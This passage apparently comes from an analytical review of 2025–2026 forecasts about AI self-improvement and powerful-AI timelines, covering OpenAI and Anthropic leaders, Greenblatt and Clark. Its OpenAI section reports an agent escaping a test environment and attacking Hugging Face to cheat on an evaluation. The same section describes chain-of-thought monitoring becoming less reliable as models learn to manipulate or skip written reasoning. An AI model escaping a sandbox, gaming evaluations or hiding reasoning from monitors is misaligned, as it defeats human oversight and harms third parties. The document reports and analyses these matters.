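Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a more detailed argument for gradual change on X in mid-2025. Wei agreed with Altman that the change would be gentle, but he thought it had not begun, since AI did not yet improve itself. Once it did, he expected the process to be extremely gradual and probably take about a decade.

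Wei argued that a model would learn to train its successor gradually, and that its first attempts would take more time and computing power than human researchers would need. This is plausible, but it leaves open how long the inefficient period would last. AI agents can make many attempts in parallel, so a model might get through it in months.

Wei also expected self-improvement to reach some subjects long before others. Mathematics and coding already have training methods, while improving at a language with only a few hundred speakers would require collecting more data. But AI research depends heavily on mathematics and coding and not at all on rare languages, so slow progress in the hardest subjects would do little to slow the feedback loop. Pachocki later made the related point that AI needs to surpass only enough human abilities, not all of them, to become very useful or very dangerous.

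Wei's best argument was that AI progress comes from experiments, and even an agent several times better than the best people at designing them would have to wait for them to run. The main counterargument comes from the Forethought paper (Eth and Davidson, 2025), which concludes that feedback could outpace diminishing returns. But its data come from years when researchers had more and more computing power, so they can't cleanly show what would happen if the number of researchers grew enormously while the supply of chips barely grew.

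Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* takes a position close to Wei's. It says that self-improvement is real and that AI tools are "abruptly transforming engineering and research jobs", but argues that this does not lead to a fast takeoff. The way researchers work can change a lot while results arrive at a steady pace, if the problems keep getting harder.

Mowshowitz's remaining objections to Altman are about what happens to people, however long the process takes. Altman argued that people can adapt to almost anything, and pointed to the new jobs that followed the industrial revolution. Mowshowitz replied that earlier tools left humans as the most capable agents, but superintelligence would not. Like Cotra, he cited chess, where human partners eventually stopped improving a computer's play.

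Altman partly answered this in the essay by saying that people care about what other people do and don't care much about machines. Chess supports his point to some extent, since people still want to watch humans play it. This preference might preserve some kinds of work, but it wouldn't keep people in charge of systems more capable than they are.

For a gentle takeoff, Altman relied on a two-step plan to solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Mowshowitz complained that the first step amounted to "solve alignment", with no account of how. The gentle outcome depends entirely on that step succeeding, so although a short essay about the future needn't contain a research programme, this one describes a good takeoff and gives little reason to expect it.

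### OpenAI's later statements

Nine days after its October livestream, OpenAI published its own version of the argument, *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). The company judged existing systems to be "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". It expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The 2026 forecast proved too cautious. By September of that year, Pachocki wrote that models carried out research projects and were starting to push the boundaries of science.

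OpenAI still expected daily life to feel "surprisingly constant", because "the way we live has a lot of inertia". It was less sure than Altman had been about the takeoff itself. It described two schools of thought. In one, AI spreads like the printing press or the internet, and society has time to adapt. In the other, superintelligence develops at a speed humanity has never seen, and ordinary regulation can't do much about it. OpenAI made recommendations for both cases without choosing between them. It also asked whether the whole field should slow down as it got closer to systems capable of recursive self-improvement.

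A month later Altman sounded less relaxed about the pace. He told the television host Jimmy Fallon that he worried about "the rate of change that's happening in the world right now", as Fortune (2025) reported, and said the world had never adopted another technology so fast. This is in tension with the idea that inertia will keep life constant, since inertia can soften AI's arrival only if people adopt it slowly.

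In July 2026 Altman went further than in the essay. "We are now, like, in the singularity", he said on the Relentless podcast, adding that he expected it to be "hugely positive". The week before, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, asked Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group whether the incident supported Altman's claim. Jackson thought it did not, because the agent was still pursuing a task that people had set, could not sustain itself, and stopped when OpenAI shut it down.

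Altman did not say how his remark could be tested. As Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out, if the singularity can begin while people remain in control and daily life seems normal, any new AI ability can count as a sign that it has arrived. It would be hard to find evidence against such a claim.

### Pachocki's warning

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Pachocki called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. He set out his views at length on 6 September 2026, the day OpenAI announced its research intern.

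In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalled the first results, three years earlier, that convinced him OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering. He had "a strong expectation" that the speed of progress since then could continue into recursive self-improvement. He wrote that, on the current path, the systems of the next few years were "likely to represent further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" and would increasingly drive their own development.

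Pachocki based this forecast on unpublished internal results and gave no percentage. The forecast is more modest than it may sound, because another jump as large as the last one, over a similar period, would mean that progress had continued at the same pace. Only the words "or larger" allow for acceleration, and they do not imply research ten times as fast. The forecast therefore fits Altman's smooth curve quite well.

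He expected people's experience to be very different. He called for "extreme caution" and worried that "no one is prepared" for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly. His reasons were mostly about alignment and monitoring.

Pachocki divides alignment into two problems. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to do its assigned task. Value alignment is whether it holds to broader principles when its instructions are unclear or its situation is unfamiliar, and he thinks this matters more in the long run. Developers have two main ways to train for it, and he finds both fragile. They can reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, but the lessons may not carry over to situations that training didn't cover. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that violated the spirit of their training. Developers can also build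 on the well-behaved characters a model has absorbed from its training text. But if the model is then trained hard on very difficult goals, it can learn to use good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves them.

He also described GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but he worried that alignment might not improve faster than intelligence does.

Since nobody has a good theory of how training carries over to new situations, Pachocki puts even more weight on checking the results. OpenAI's main method is to monitor the chain of thought, the steps a reasoning model writes out on the way to an answer. OpenAI rewards the model for the outcome and tries not to reward or punish the steps, so training gives the model no direct incentive to leave bad intentions out of them. OpenAI hid these steps from users of its first reasoning model, mainly to avoid pressure to tidy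 them up.

Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this was "progressively diminishing", for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. He hoped new training methods, and monitors with access to a network's internal activity, would help. Even so, he expected confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

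A lack of confidence slows a company only if the company chooses to wait, unlike the constraints Wei described, such as the time experiments take. Pachocki thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

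He also said the best argument he knew for moving quickly is that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure computer systems and stop rogue agents. He accepted this argument but would not let it excuse "recklessness". OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes that is the only way to stay at the frontier, yet he does not think the field as a whole should greatly accelerate this research, especially in the short term. This tension in his position is unresolved. Every leading company could reason the same way, and then none of them would slow down.

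### Where OpenAI's leaders differ

Altman and Pachocki still agree on much. In 2026 they published a joint note on the company's goals, which TechRadar covered under the headline *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*. Pachocki's essay lists three priorities from their shared plan, and the first is to build an automated researcher, use it to work on alignment and find ways for people to stay involved. Neither claims that people are no longer involved. OpenAI stated in a report published alongside Pachocki's essay that people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems" (Fortune, 2026).

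Altman and Pachocki differ over what would make the takeoff gentle. Altman relied on human adaptability, and closed his essay with the hope that humanity would scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". Pachocki thinks developers and governments will have to give people the time they need by holding systems back when nobody can vouch for them. Some of the difference may come from the 15 months between the two essays, during which the models improved a great deal and became harder to monitor. But Altman was still cheerful in July 2026, only six weeks before Pachocki's warning. In 2023, OpenAI expected the final stages to go quickly and thought developers might have to slow down together, which is closer to Pachocki's view than to Altman's essay.

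## Anthropic's "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

Anthropic's best-known forecast covers much more than AI research. In October 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, described what advanced AI might do for medicine, poverty and government in the five to ten years after it arrived. He needed a starting point for those years, and he disliked the term AGI, which he found imprecise and full of hype. He therefore defined "powerful AI" as a system with six properties:

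- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write "extremely good novels" and write difficult software from scratch.
- It can use everything available to a person working at a computer, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, and does so with more skill than the most capable humans.
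- It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and do them alone, asking for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do.

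Amodei summarized this list as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but that there were also ways it "could take much longer". He gave no probability and set the question of timing aside, because the essay was about what would happen after powerful AI arrived.

### Why the milestone is broader than automated research

AI researchers do nearly all their work at computers, and most of it is programming, mathematics and engineering. A system that outdid Nobel laureates in those fields, worked alone for weeks and ran in millions of copies could presumably do the whole job. Powerful AI would therefore include the automated researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028. But a system could build its own successor without being powerful AI, because it might still be bad at writing novels or planning biology experiments. Anyone who expects powerful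 AI by some date should therefore expect automated AI research by then, and probably earlier.

In 2024 Amodei discussed AI that builds better AI only in a footnote. He thought it would probably happen, but that its effect would be "smaller than you might imagine", because extra intelligence helps less and less when something else is in short supply. For example, cells grow at a fixed speed, and particle physicists with too little data can't make up for it by being cleverer. He therefore rejected the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within seconds or days, but he also rejected the idea that it would add very little.

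By January 2026 he was citing AI's help with AI research, a feedback loop he had played down 15 months earlier, as one reason to expect powerful AI soon. This doesn't contradict the footnote, which was mostly about how fast the other sciences would move and allowed that AI itself would "continue to get smarter quickly".

### How the date changed

Anthropic published two versions of its forecast in March 2025, when it sent the White House recommendations for a national AI plan. Anthropic (2025) wrote in its submission that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but in a summary on its website it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It credited the second version to Amodei's essay, which contains no such forecast.

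The submission's "could emerge as soon as" gives the earliest plausible date, and someone who saw only a 10% chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 could honestly write it. The website's "we expect" normally means that something is more likely than not. The website's date range also ended in early 2027, while the submission's included all of that year. If powerful AI hasn't appeared by the middle of 2027, the website's forecast will have failed and the submission's won't have.

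Elsewhere in the submission, Anthropic claimed more firmly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. The three statements fit together best if the company was nearly sure that powerful AI would arrive by then and thought late 2026 was possible. Amodei gave a similar estimate in another statement, "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)".

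The definition also became easier to meet. Both 2025 versions required abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel laureates, and neither list of properties included the millions of copies or their speed.

In January 2026, Amodei returned to the full definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", though it could also be "considerably further out". Later in the essay, he gave it a "decent chance" of arriving within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few. Like Altman's "plausible", these phrases don't specify a probability.

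His main argument came from scaling laws, the observation that AI systems get predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks. Three years earlier, he wrote, AI could barely write a line of code, and now some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to it. He said the trend was "not certain" to continue, but that if it did, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. He then asked readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, and to consider how a national security adviser would see it.

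Press coverage dropped some of the essay's hedging. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a "strong belief" that the country of geniuses would arrive within a year or two, a stronger claim than the essay's "decent chance." Fortune (2026) stayed closer to the essay's wording, reporting that such systems "may" appear as soon as the next one to two years.

Anthropic used the word "expect" again in May, with a later date. Its paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026), described 2028 as a time "when we expect transformative AI systems to have arrived". The paper equated transformative AI with the country of geniuses, which it said "may be close at hand". This is consistent with the website's forecast, since systems that arrive by early 2027 would also be there in 2028. Anthropic may have chosen 2028 as a safe year in which to set the paper's scenarios, but it did not repeat the earlier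 date.

A month later, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws continued "for only a year or two longer", which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. "Likely" is stronger than "decent chance", but this time the prediction depends on the scaling laws continuing. The estimate was one to two years in both January and June, so the end of the range moved from January to June 2028. That shift is too small to call a delay, given how rough the estimate is. But if the estimate is still one to two years in 2028, it will no longer be useful as a forecast.

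In October, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. By his reading, Anthropic believes it will lose to its rivals without it. In November, a group found that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as in the previous year, despite Amodei's calls to slow down (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). If that pace lasts, work that would have taken two years at the 2025 rate will take one, but nobody knows how much work remains.

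### Greenblatt's test

Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. In November 2025 he tried to state the website's forecast precisely enough that it could fail. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he argued that a system fitting Amodei's description should be able to do three things:

- carry AI research forward with essentially no human help, at least as fast as people would;
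- do virtually all the research that can be done remotely at any one company or laboratory, in most scientific fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

He would call the forecast clearly false if AI was obviously incapable of all three by the start of July 2027. Anthropic's wording ranged from "could" to "we expect", so he assumed a probability of about 50%.

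Greenblatt also wanted signs that would show up sooner. Apart from Amodei's forecast of how much code AI would write, Anthropic had published no interim predictions, so Greenblatt made some on its behalf. He started from the AI 2027 scenario, which reaches this level of ability in September 2027. He judged that real progress in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario, so 27 months of the scenario's progress would have to happen in the 17 months before March 2027.

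| Date | What should be true if powerful AI arrives in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI makes research engineers about 1.3 times as fast |
| March 2026 | Engineers are 1.8 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks that take them a day |
| June 2026 | Engineers are almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Engineers are about 5 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks of many months |
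| December 2026 | AI does all or virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does all or virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Between March and June 2026, the tasks in this table grow from eight working hours to 80, doubling about every 27 days. The length of software tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, had been growing much more slowly. Greenblatt extrapolated that it would reach 16 hours at a 50% success rate by the end of 2026, or three hours at 80%, and he expected AI to do worse on the messier work inside companies.

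He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. He expected December 2026 to look roughly like the table's entry for March 2026, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast and AI typically completing tasks that take nearly a day.

Greenblatt agreed that AI could speed up its own development, making past trends underestimate future progress, but he thought this would come later. He estimated that even if AI made engineers ten times as fast, AI progress might be only 70% faster. Amdahl's law gives the same result if engineering accounts for a little under half of the work that limits progress. He also expected many persistent gaps in AI's skills, and thought one to four years might pass between the automation of engineering and powerful AI.

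He had more sympathy for the objection that AI might need only another 18 months to fully master this kind of software work, since it could hardly do it in mid-2024 and was fairly good at it 18 months later. He widened his uncertainty because the trend he relied on was short.

Readers of the post challenged Greenblatt from both sides. One thought the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every three and a half months rather than every seven, and pointed to the gold-medal scores of OpenAI and Google at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Greenblatt answered that he already expected a doubling time of about five and a half months, and that Anthropic's date required one of less than a month. Even at the reader's faster rate, AI would only be able to complete tasks of about three days by December 2026.

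Other readers doubted that Anthropic still believed the forecast. One suspected it was an outdated company position that nobody had withdrawn. Another noted that Anthropic was projecting revenue of $70 billion for 2028, which seemed very low if it expected to have a country of geniuses by then. A third replied that no company could include such an event in a financial projection. The third reader has a point, since investors would probably distrust any figure that included it.

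### What happened to the intermediate signs

Within six months, Greenblatt had raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering). This estimate is for automated research, so it doesn't replace his 6% for powerful AI. He also now expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, but only if the tasks were cheap and easy to check and needed few new ideas. His earlier forecast for such tasks had been much too low.

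In April 2026, Anthropic's employees reported that AI made them about four times as productive on average, a level the table doesn't reach until between June and September. Greenblatt doubted this figure. In a follow-up listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if the fourfold gain were real. He estimated a gain of about 1.7 times across all the labour that goes into AI research, which is close to the table's figure for March, although the table covers only engineers.

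OpenAI's results from the autumn support the lower estimate. In the table, AI can complete most tasks that are many months long by September 2026. That month, OpenAI reported that its models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks without help. Research tasks may be harder than engineering tasks, and OpenAI's models are not Anthropic's, but these differences probably don't explain a gap between a day and many months. For ordinary work, Greenblatt's prediction for the end of 2026 looks about right.

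### The six properties in December 2026

Of Amodei's examples of Nobel-level intelligence, AI has most clearly achieved proving unsolved theorems. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Few human mathematicians have done anything comparable. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*).

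The definition requires this level in "most relevant fields", though, and a computer can't check a novel or a theory in biology the way it can check a proof. Programming is somewhere in between. AI can write very large programs when the result is easy to test, but in November OpenAI's agents still failed at most complex coding tasks for inference. AI therefore meets the intelligence property in mathematics, arguably meets it in much of programming, and has not yet been shown to meet it in most of the other fields.

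Amodei wrote in January that models were "advancing fairly uniformly along every dimension", so this unevenness might not matter in the end. If he is right, the weak subjects are only a little behind the strong ones and will soon catch up. OpenAI's results make this doubtful in the short term, because the same agents did well at checking training runs, and a single research organisation does both kinds of work.

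AI already has the access to computers that the definition requires. Models can read and produce text, handle sound and images, operate a mouse and keyboard, and browse the internet. They don't yet do all of this better than the most capable people. They come closest in computer security. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks by itself. Anthropic reported that the model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. This is strong evidence for one skill, but the definition covers every kind of work that people do at a computer.

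Greenblatt pointed out that working alone for weeks could mean doing tasks that would take a person weeks, or running for weeks without help. By either definition, AI can work alone for hours and often for days. In January Amodei cited METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability, and by April Greenblatt was describing far larger software projects. But a smart employee gets through a week of ordinary work much more than half the time, including the parts that nobody can easily check. AI partly has this property, but it lacks reliability on messy work.

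Taken literally, the property concerning robots and laboratory equipment requires only that the system can control existing machines through a computer. Language models have been able to send commands to instruments and robots for several years. A stricter reading requires the system to run a laboratory as well as an expert scientist does, and no AI system has been shown to do this. The 2024 essay supports the stricter reading, because Amodei imagined a "virtual biologist" who would design and direct experiments.

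Models had reached the required speed before the forecast. In 2024 Amodei noted that they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. A person who takes 20 minutes to write a page is 60 times slower. The number of copies is harder to confirm. Amodei tied his figure of millions to the size of the computing clusters he expected by about 2027, and Anthropic has not said how many copies of its best model it could run on the computers that trained it. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic's commitments to buy computing total roughly $800 billion, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle. But millions of copies would be a country of geniuses only if each copy also had the other abilities.

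Copies can certainly work independently, as they do when OpenAI's researchers run four or more agents at once. They can also collaborate to some extent, as Claude agents did in Anthropic's April 2026 demonstration, but people set the problem and the scoring for them, which human collaborators in a company do for themselves.

Powerful AI had not arrived by early December 2026. AI had met the speed requirement and most of the computer access requirement, and in mathematics it had performed at least as well as the definition requires. It fell short mainly in breadth and in reliability over long tasks, which matter most for replacing a whole research staff.

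### What would count as a miss

The website's March 2025 forecast has the earliest deadline. If "early 2027" means the first half of the year, the forecast fails unless AI can do at least one of the three things on Greenblatt's list by the start of July 2027. This standard is lenient, since a system that automated only AI research would meet it but not Amodei's definition. Automated research may also be the hardest item for outsiders to check, because a company could keep such a system to itself for months.

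The submitted wording, "could emerge as soon as", can't be proven wrong by any date. But the same document's claim about the current administration is unhedged, and it will be wrong if there is no powerful AI by 20 January 2029. The May 2026 paper should be judged by the end of 2028 at the latest. Amodei's June forecast should be judged by the middle of 2028, provided that the scaling laws have held until then, but he did not explain how to decide whether they have.

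If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, that would be only modest evidence against Anthropic's judgment. If the company meant a 50% chance, Greenblatt's 6% forecast makes this outcome about 1.9 times as likely as Anthropic's does (94% against 50%). Powerful AI arriving by then would be stronger evidence in Anthropic's favor, because its forecast gave that about eight times the probability his did. Greenblatt asked mainly that, if the date passes without powerful AI, the people who made the forecast admit it and say what they now expect.

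## Anthropic's forecast of AI that builds its own successor

Jack Clark forecast a narrower event than Amodei's powerful AI and, unlike Amodei, gave it a probability. On 4 May 2026, in *Automating AI Research*, Clark put the chance that AI research will happen with no humans involved by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He called this a "reluctant view" because he wasn't sure society was ready for it.

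He described the event in three ways. Early in the essay, he wrote of an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Near the end, he wrote of a frontier model that can "autonomously train a successor version of itself". That same week he told Axios it was "more likely than not" that by the end of 2028 someone could ask an AI system to make a better version of itself, and it would do so "completely autonomously".

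Only the Axios wording requires the successor to be better. A model that reran its own training recipe without help would have trained a successor, but it wouldn't have advanced AI. Clark probably means the stricter version, since the main obstacle he names is a lack of creativity, and a model doesn't need creativity to rerun a recipe.

He didn't expect the event in 2026, but he thought a small model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, as a proof of concept. Frontier models would be harder because they cost far more and many people work extremely hard on them. He said that if he had to give a probability for 2027, it would be 30%. The two figures imply about a 43% chance of it happening in 2028 if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027 (30 of the remaining 70 points).

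Clark also wrote that if 2028 ends without it, the current approach to AI will have revealed "some fundamental deficiency" that only human invention can fix. That seems too strong. Someone who thinks an event has a 43% chance of happening in 2028 should normally think it has a fair chance in 2029 as well. A chip shortage or a company's decision to wait could delay it by a year even if the approach has no such deficiency.

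In January 2026, Amodei had suggested an even earlier date. He wrote that AI might be only one to two years from building its next generation by itself, but he gave no probability.

### Clark's reasons

Clark relied mostly on public information. He accepted that every benchmark has flaws and asked readers to look at the pattern across many benchmarks.

| Test | What the AI has to do | Early result | Later result |
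|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix real problems in open-source software | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
| METR's time horizon | Complete software tasks, ranked by how long they take people, half the time | 30 seconds (2022) | About 12 hours (2026) |
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Rerun a published paper's code and reproduce its results | About 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
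| MLE-Bench | Build machine-learning systems for 75 data-science contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| PostTrainBench | Train small open models to score higher on a benchmark | | 25–28%, against 51% for human-trained versions (April 2026) |

Of the tests in the table, PostTrainBench comes closest to the event Clark is forecasting, since post-training is part of building any new model. It is also the one where AI most clearly trails people. The human score comes from the versions that the models' developers released, so the agents are competing with skilled professionals. But these models are far smaller than frontier models, and they are already pre-trained when the agents start.

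Clark added that AI was getting better at writing kernels, the code that maps a model's calculations onto a chip, though he noted that kernels are unusually easy to check. AI agents had also begun to manage other agents, with some acting as directors or critics and others as engineers. A great deal of money was also going into automating AI research. OpenAI had announced its AI research intern, and a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence had just raised $500 million for this purpose.

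From this he concluded that everything needed to automate the engineering was in place. He thought the research was mostly like building with Lego, and less like discovering general relativity. Much of it is running variations on existing experiments, and AI can choose which settings to vary. Even fairly uncreative systems could therefore advance the field, though more slowly than systems with original ideas.

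Creativity is also his main reason for thinking the event might come late. He pointed to Move 37, a famous surprise move that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program played in a 2016 match of the board game Go. He wrote that no more impressive machine insight had replaced it as the standard example in the ten years since, which he took as weak evidence against his own forecast.

Clark found another such sign later in 2026, when outside researchers reported that an agent could do the engineering for a research paper but not produce original research of publishable quality. In his newsletter issue *Self-sustaining AI viruses; pacing AI progress; confusion about AI and creativity*, he called this "somewhat bearish" for anyone expecting full recursive self-improvement soon. He also discussed ten open problems in mathematics and computer science that an OpenAI model had solved. He wrote that this could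 be creativity or great skill at problems that people had already chosen.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November does not settle that question. The proof makes it hard to argue that AI has no original ideas in mathematics, but a person had posed the problem and a computer could check the answer. An AI building its successor would have to find its own problems, and it often could not tell whether an idea was good without an expensive training run.

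### Kaplan's decision

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, had described this step as a choice. In The Guardian's *ULTIMATE RISK AI PIONEER WARNS OF DANGER OF HUMANS LOSING CONTROL* (December 2025), he said the decision on whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful could come between 2027 and 2030. He said allowing it was "kind of like letting AI kind of go".

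Kaplan's range doesn't conflict with Clark's forecast, because Clark was forecasting when AI would be able to build its own successor, and Kaplan was forecasting when people would have to decide whether to let it. A company might face that decision before the ability was complete, for instance if a model could do nearly all the work and someone proposed removing the last human approvals. It might also have the ability for a year without using it.

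### Three possible futures

A month after his own forecast, Clark published *When AI builds itself* with Marina Favaro. It combines public benchmarks with internal Anthropic figures and describes three possible scenarios.

In one future, the trend stalls and the exponential curves turn out to be S-curves. Research judgment might not improve with more computing power and data, so further progress would have to wait for an idea as important as the Transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models. Chips, electricity or data connections might also run short. Favaro and Clark included this future "for completeness" but thought it unlikely, because everything they could measure, even the quality of code, had kept rising along the same kind of curve.

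In another scenario, AI does a large part of AI development, but people still set the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic considered this the likely path, based on its evidence. It had already run into new bottlenecks, as staff working with highly capable models had more ideas, tools and projects than the company could pursue.

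The remaining possibility is full recursive self-improvement. The pace of progress would then depend on computing power and how quickly AI finds more efficient methods, and people would mostly check the work of an expanding "virtual lab". Favaro and Clark called this plausible but "not inevitable", and gave no date or probability.

In May, Clark thought it more likely than not that AI would be able to build its successor by the end of 2028. In June, he co-signed a document that described a future with people still in charge of research as the likely one. Both can be true if people stay in charge only during a stage on the way to full self-improvement. But if Clark's forecast is right, that stage would last about two and a half years at most, and the June document doesn't say it would be that short. Its authors may have disagreed about the timing, or Anthropic may have preferred not to publish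 a date under its own name.

Clark was less guarded in interviews. He told Axios that progress would "speed up in coming years rather than stay the same, or diminish" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*).

### Code and productivity

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code that never reach the main codebase. The 80% figure is conservative, because Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote, and some of the rest is code generated by ordinary programs.

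The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when agents began to work alone for longer. (The introduction to *When AI builds itself* compares the figure with 2021–2025 instead. That can't be exactly right as well, since output was already rising in 2025.)

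Favaro and Clark wrote that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The two code figures are also hard to reconcile. If each engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who now write little code by hand are unlikely to be producing more of it that way than before. Probably either Claude's share is higher than 80% or much of the remainder is automatically generated.

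More code doesn't always mean faster progress. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic gave the fixes as an example of work that would otherwise not have been done, so they didn't save the company four years.

To measure quality, Anthropic had another Claude model judge whether coding sessions had clearly succeeded without corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. One of these tasks was to find out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the problem to a single debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. The success rate depends on which tasks people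 delegate and on whether the judging model detects failures. Many, but not all, of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was now about as good as their own.

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams on how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was "somewhat lower", since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers are known to overestimate such gains. In May, METR (2026) criticised the use of a survey in Anthropic's February risk report on similar grounds, including the survey's small sample and question framing.

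It is also unclear how much a fourfold personal gain would speed up overall AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, or roughly 40-fold. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt was very sceptical of this and guessed that making everyone work about five times as fast would be enough. The disagreement matters a great deal for the 2028 forecast. If Greenblatt is right, gains like those the staff reported would already nearly double the pace of progress, whereas on Anthropic's estimate they would hardly affect it.

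### Running experiments

With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test of how well Claude can carry out research toward a fixed goal. It gives Claude code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again.

Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025. Opus 4.5 made it 16.5 times as fast in November, Opus 4.6 made it 30 times as fast in February 2026, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic concluded that Claude had become "superhuman" at this kind of work in under a year.

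The company warned against treating the 52-times result as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have already spent years tuning the code behind frontier models, so it leaves much less room. The human comparison also stops after a working day. A person with two weeks might speed the code up by well over 4 times, but Anthropic gives no figure for that. The rise from one model to the next is better evidence, since every model started from the same code.

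The April 2026 demonstration tested Claude agents on more open-ended research. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers, while two researchers closed 23%. The agents worked in parallel and shared their findings. Their computing cost about $22 an hour, less than Anthropic would pay a researcher.

Besides the failure to transfer to full-scale models, Anthropic's description of the human role is a problem. Favaro and Clark wrote that setting the direction was the only meaningful thing a person did. Clark later gave this more weight in his newsletter, writing that a researcher had to give some agents particularly good directions. Without them, he wrote, the agents made some progress but didn't explore ideas creative enough to improve the result dramatically. The project is therefore strong evidence that AI can carry out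 research once someone has given it a good direction, but weaker evidence that AI can find one itself.

### Choosing the next step

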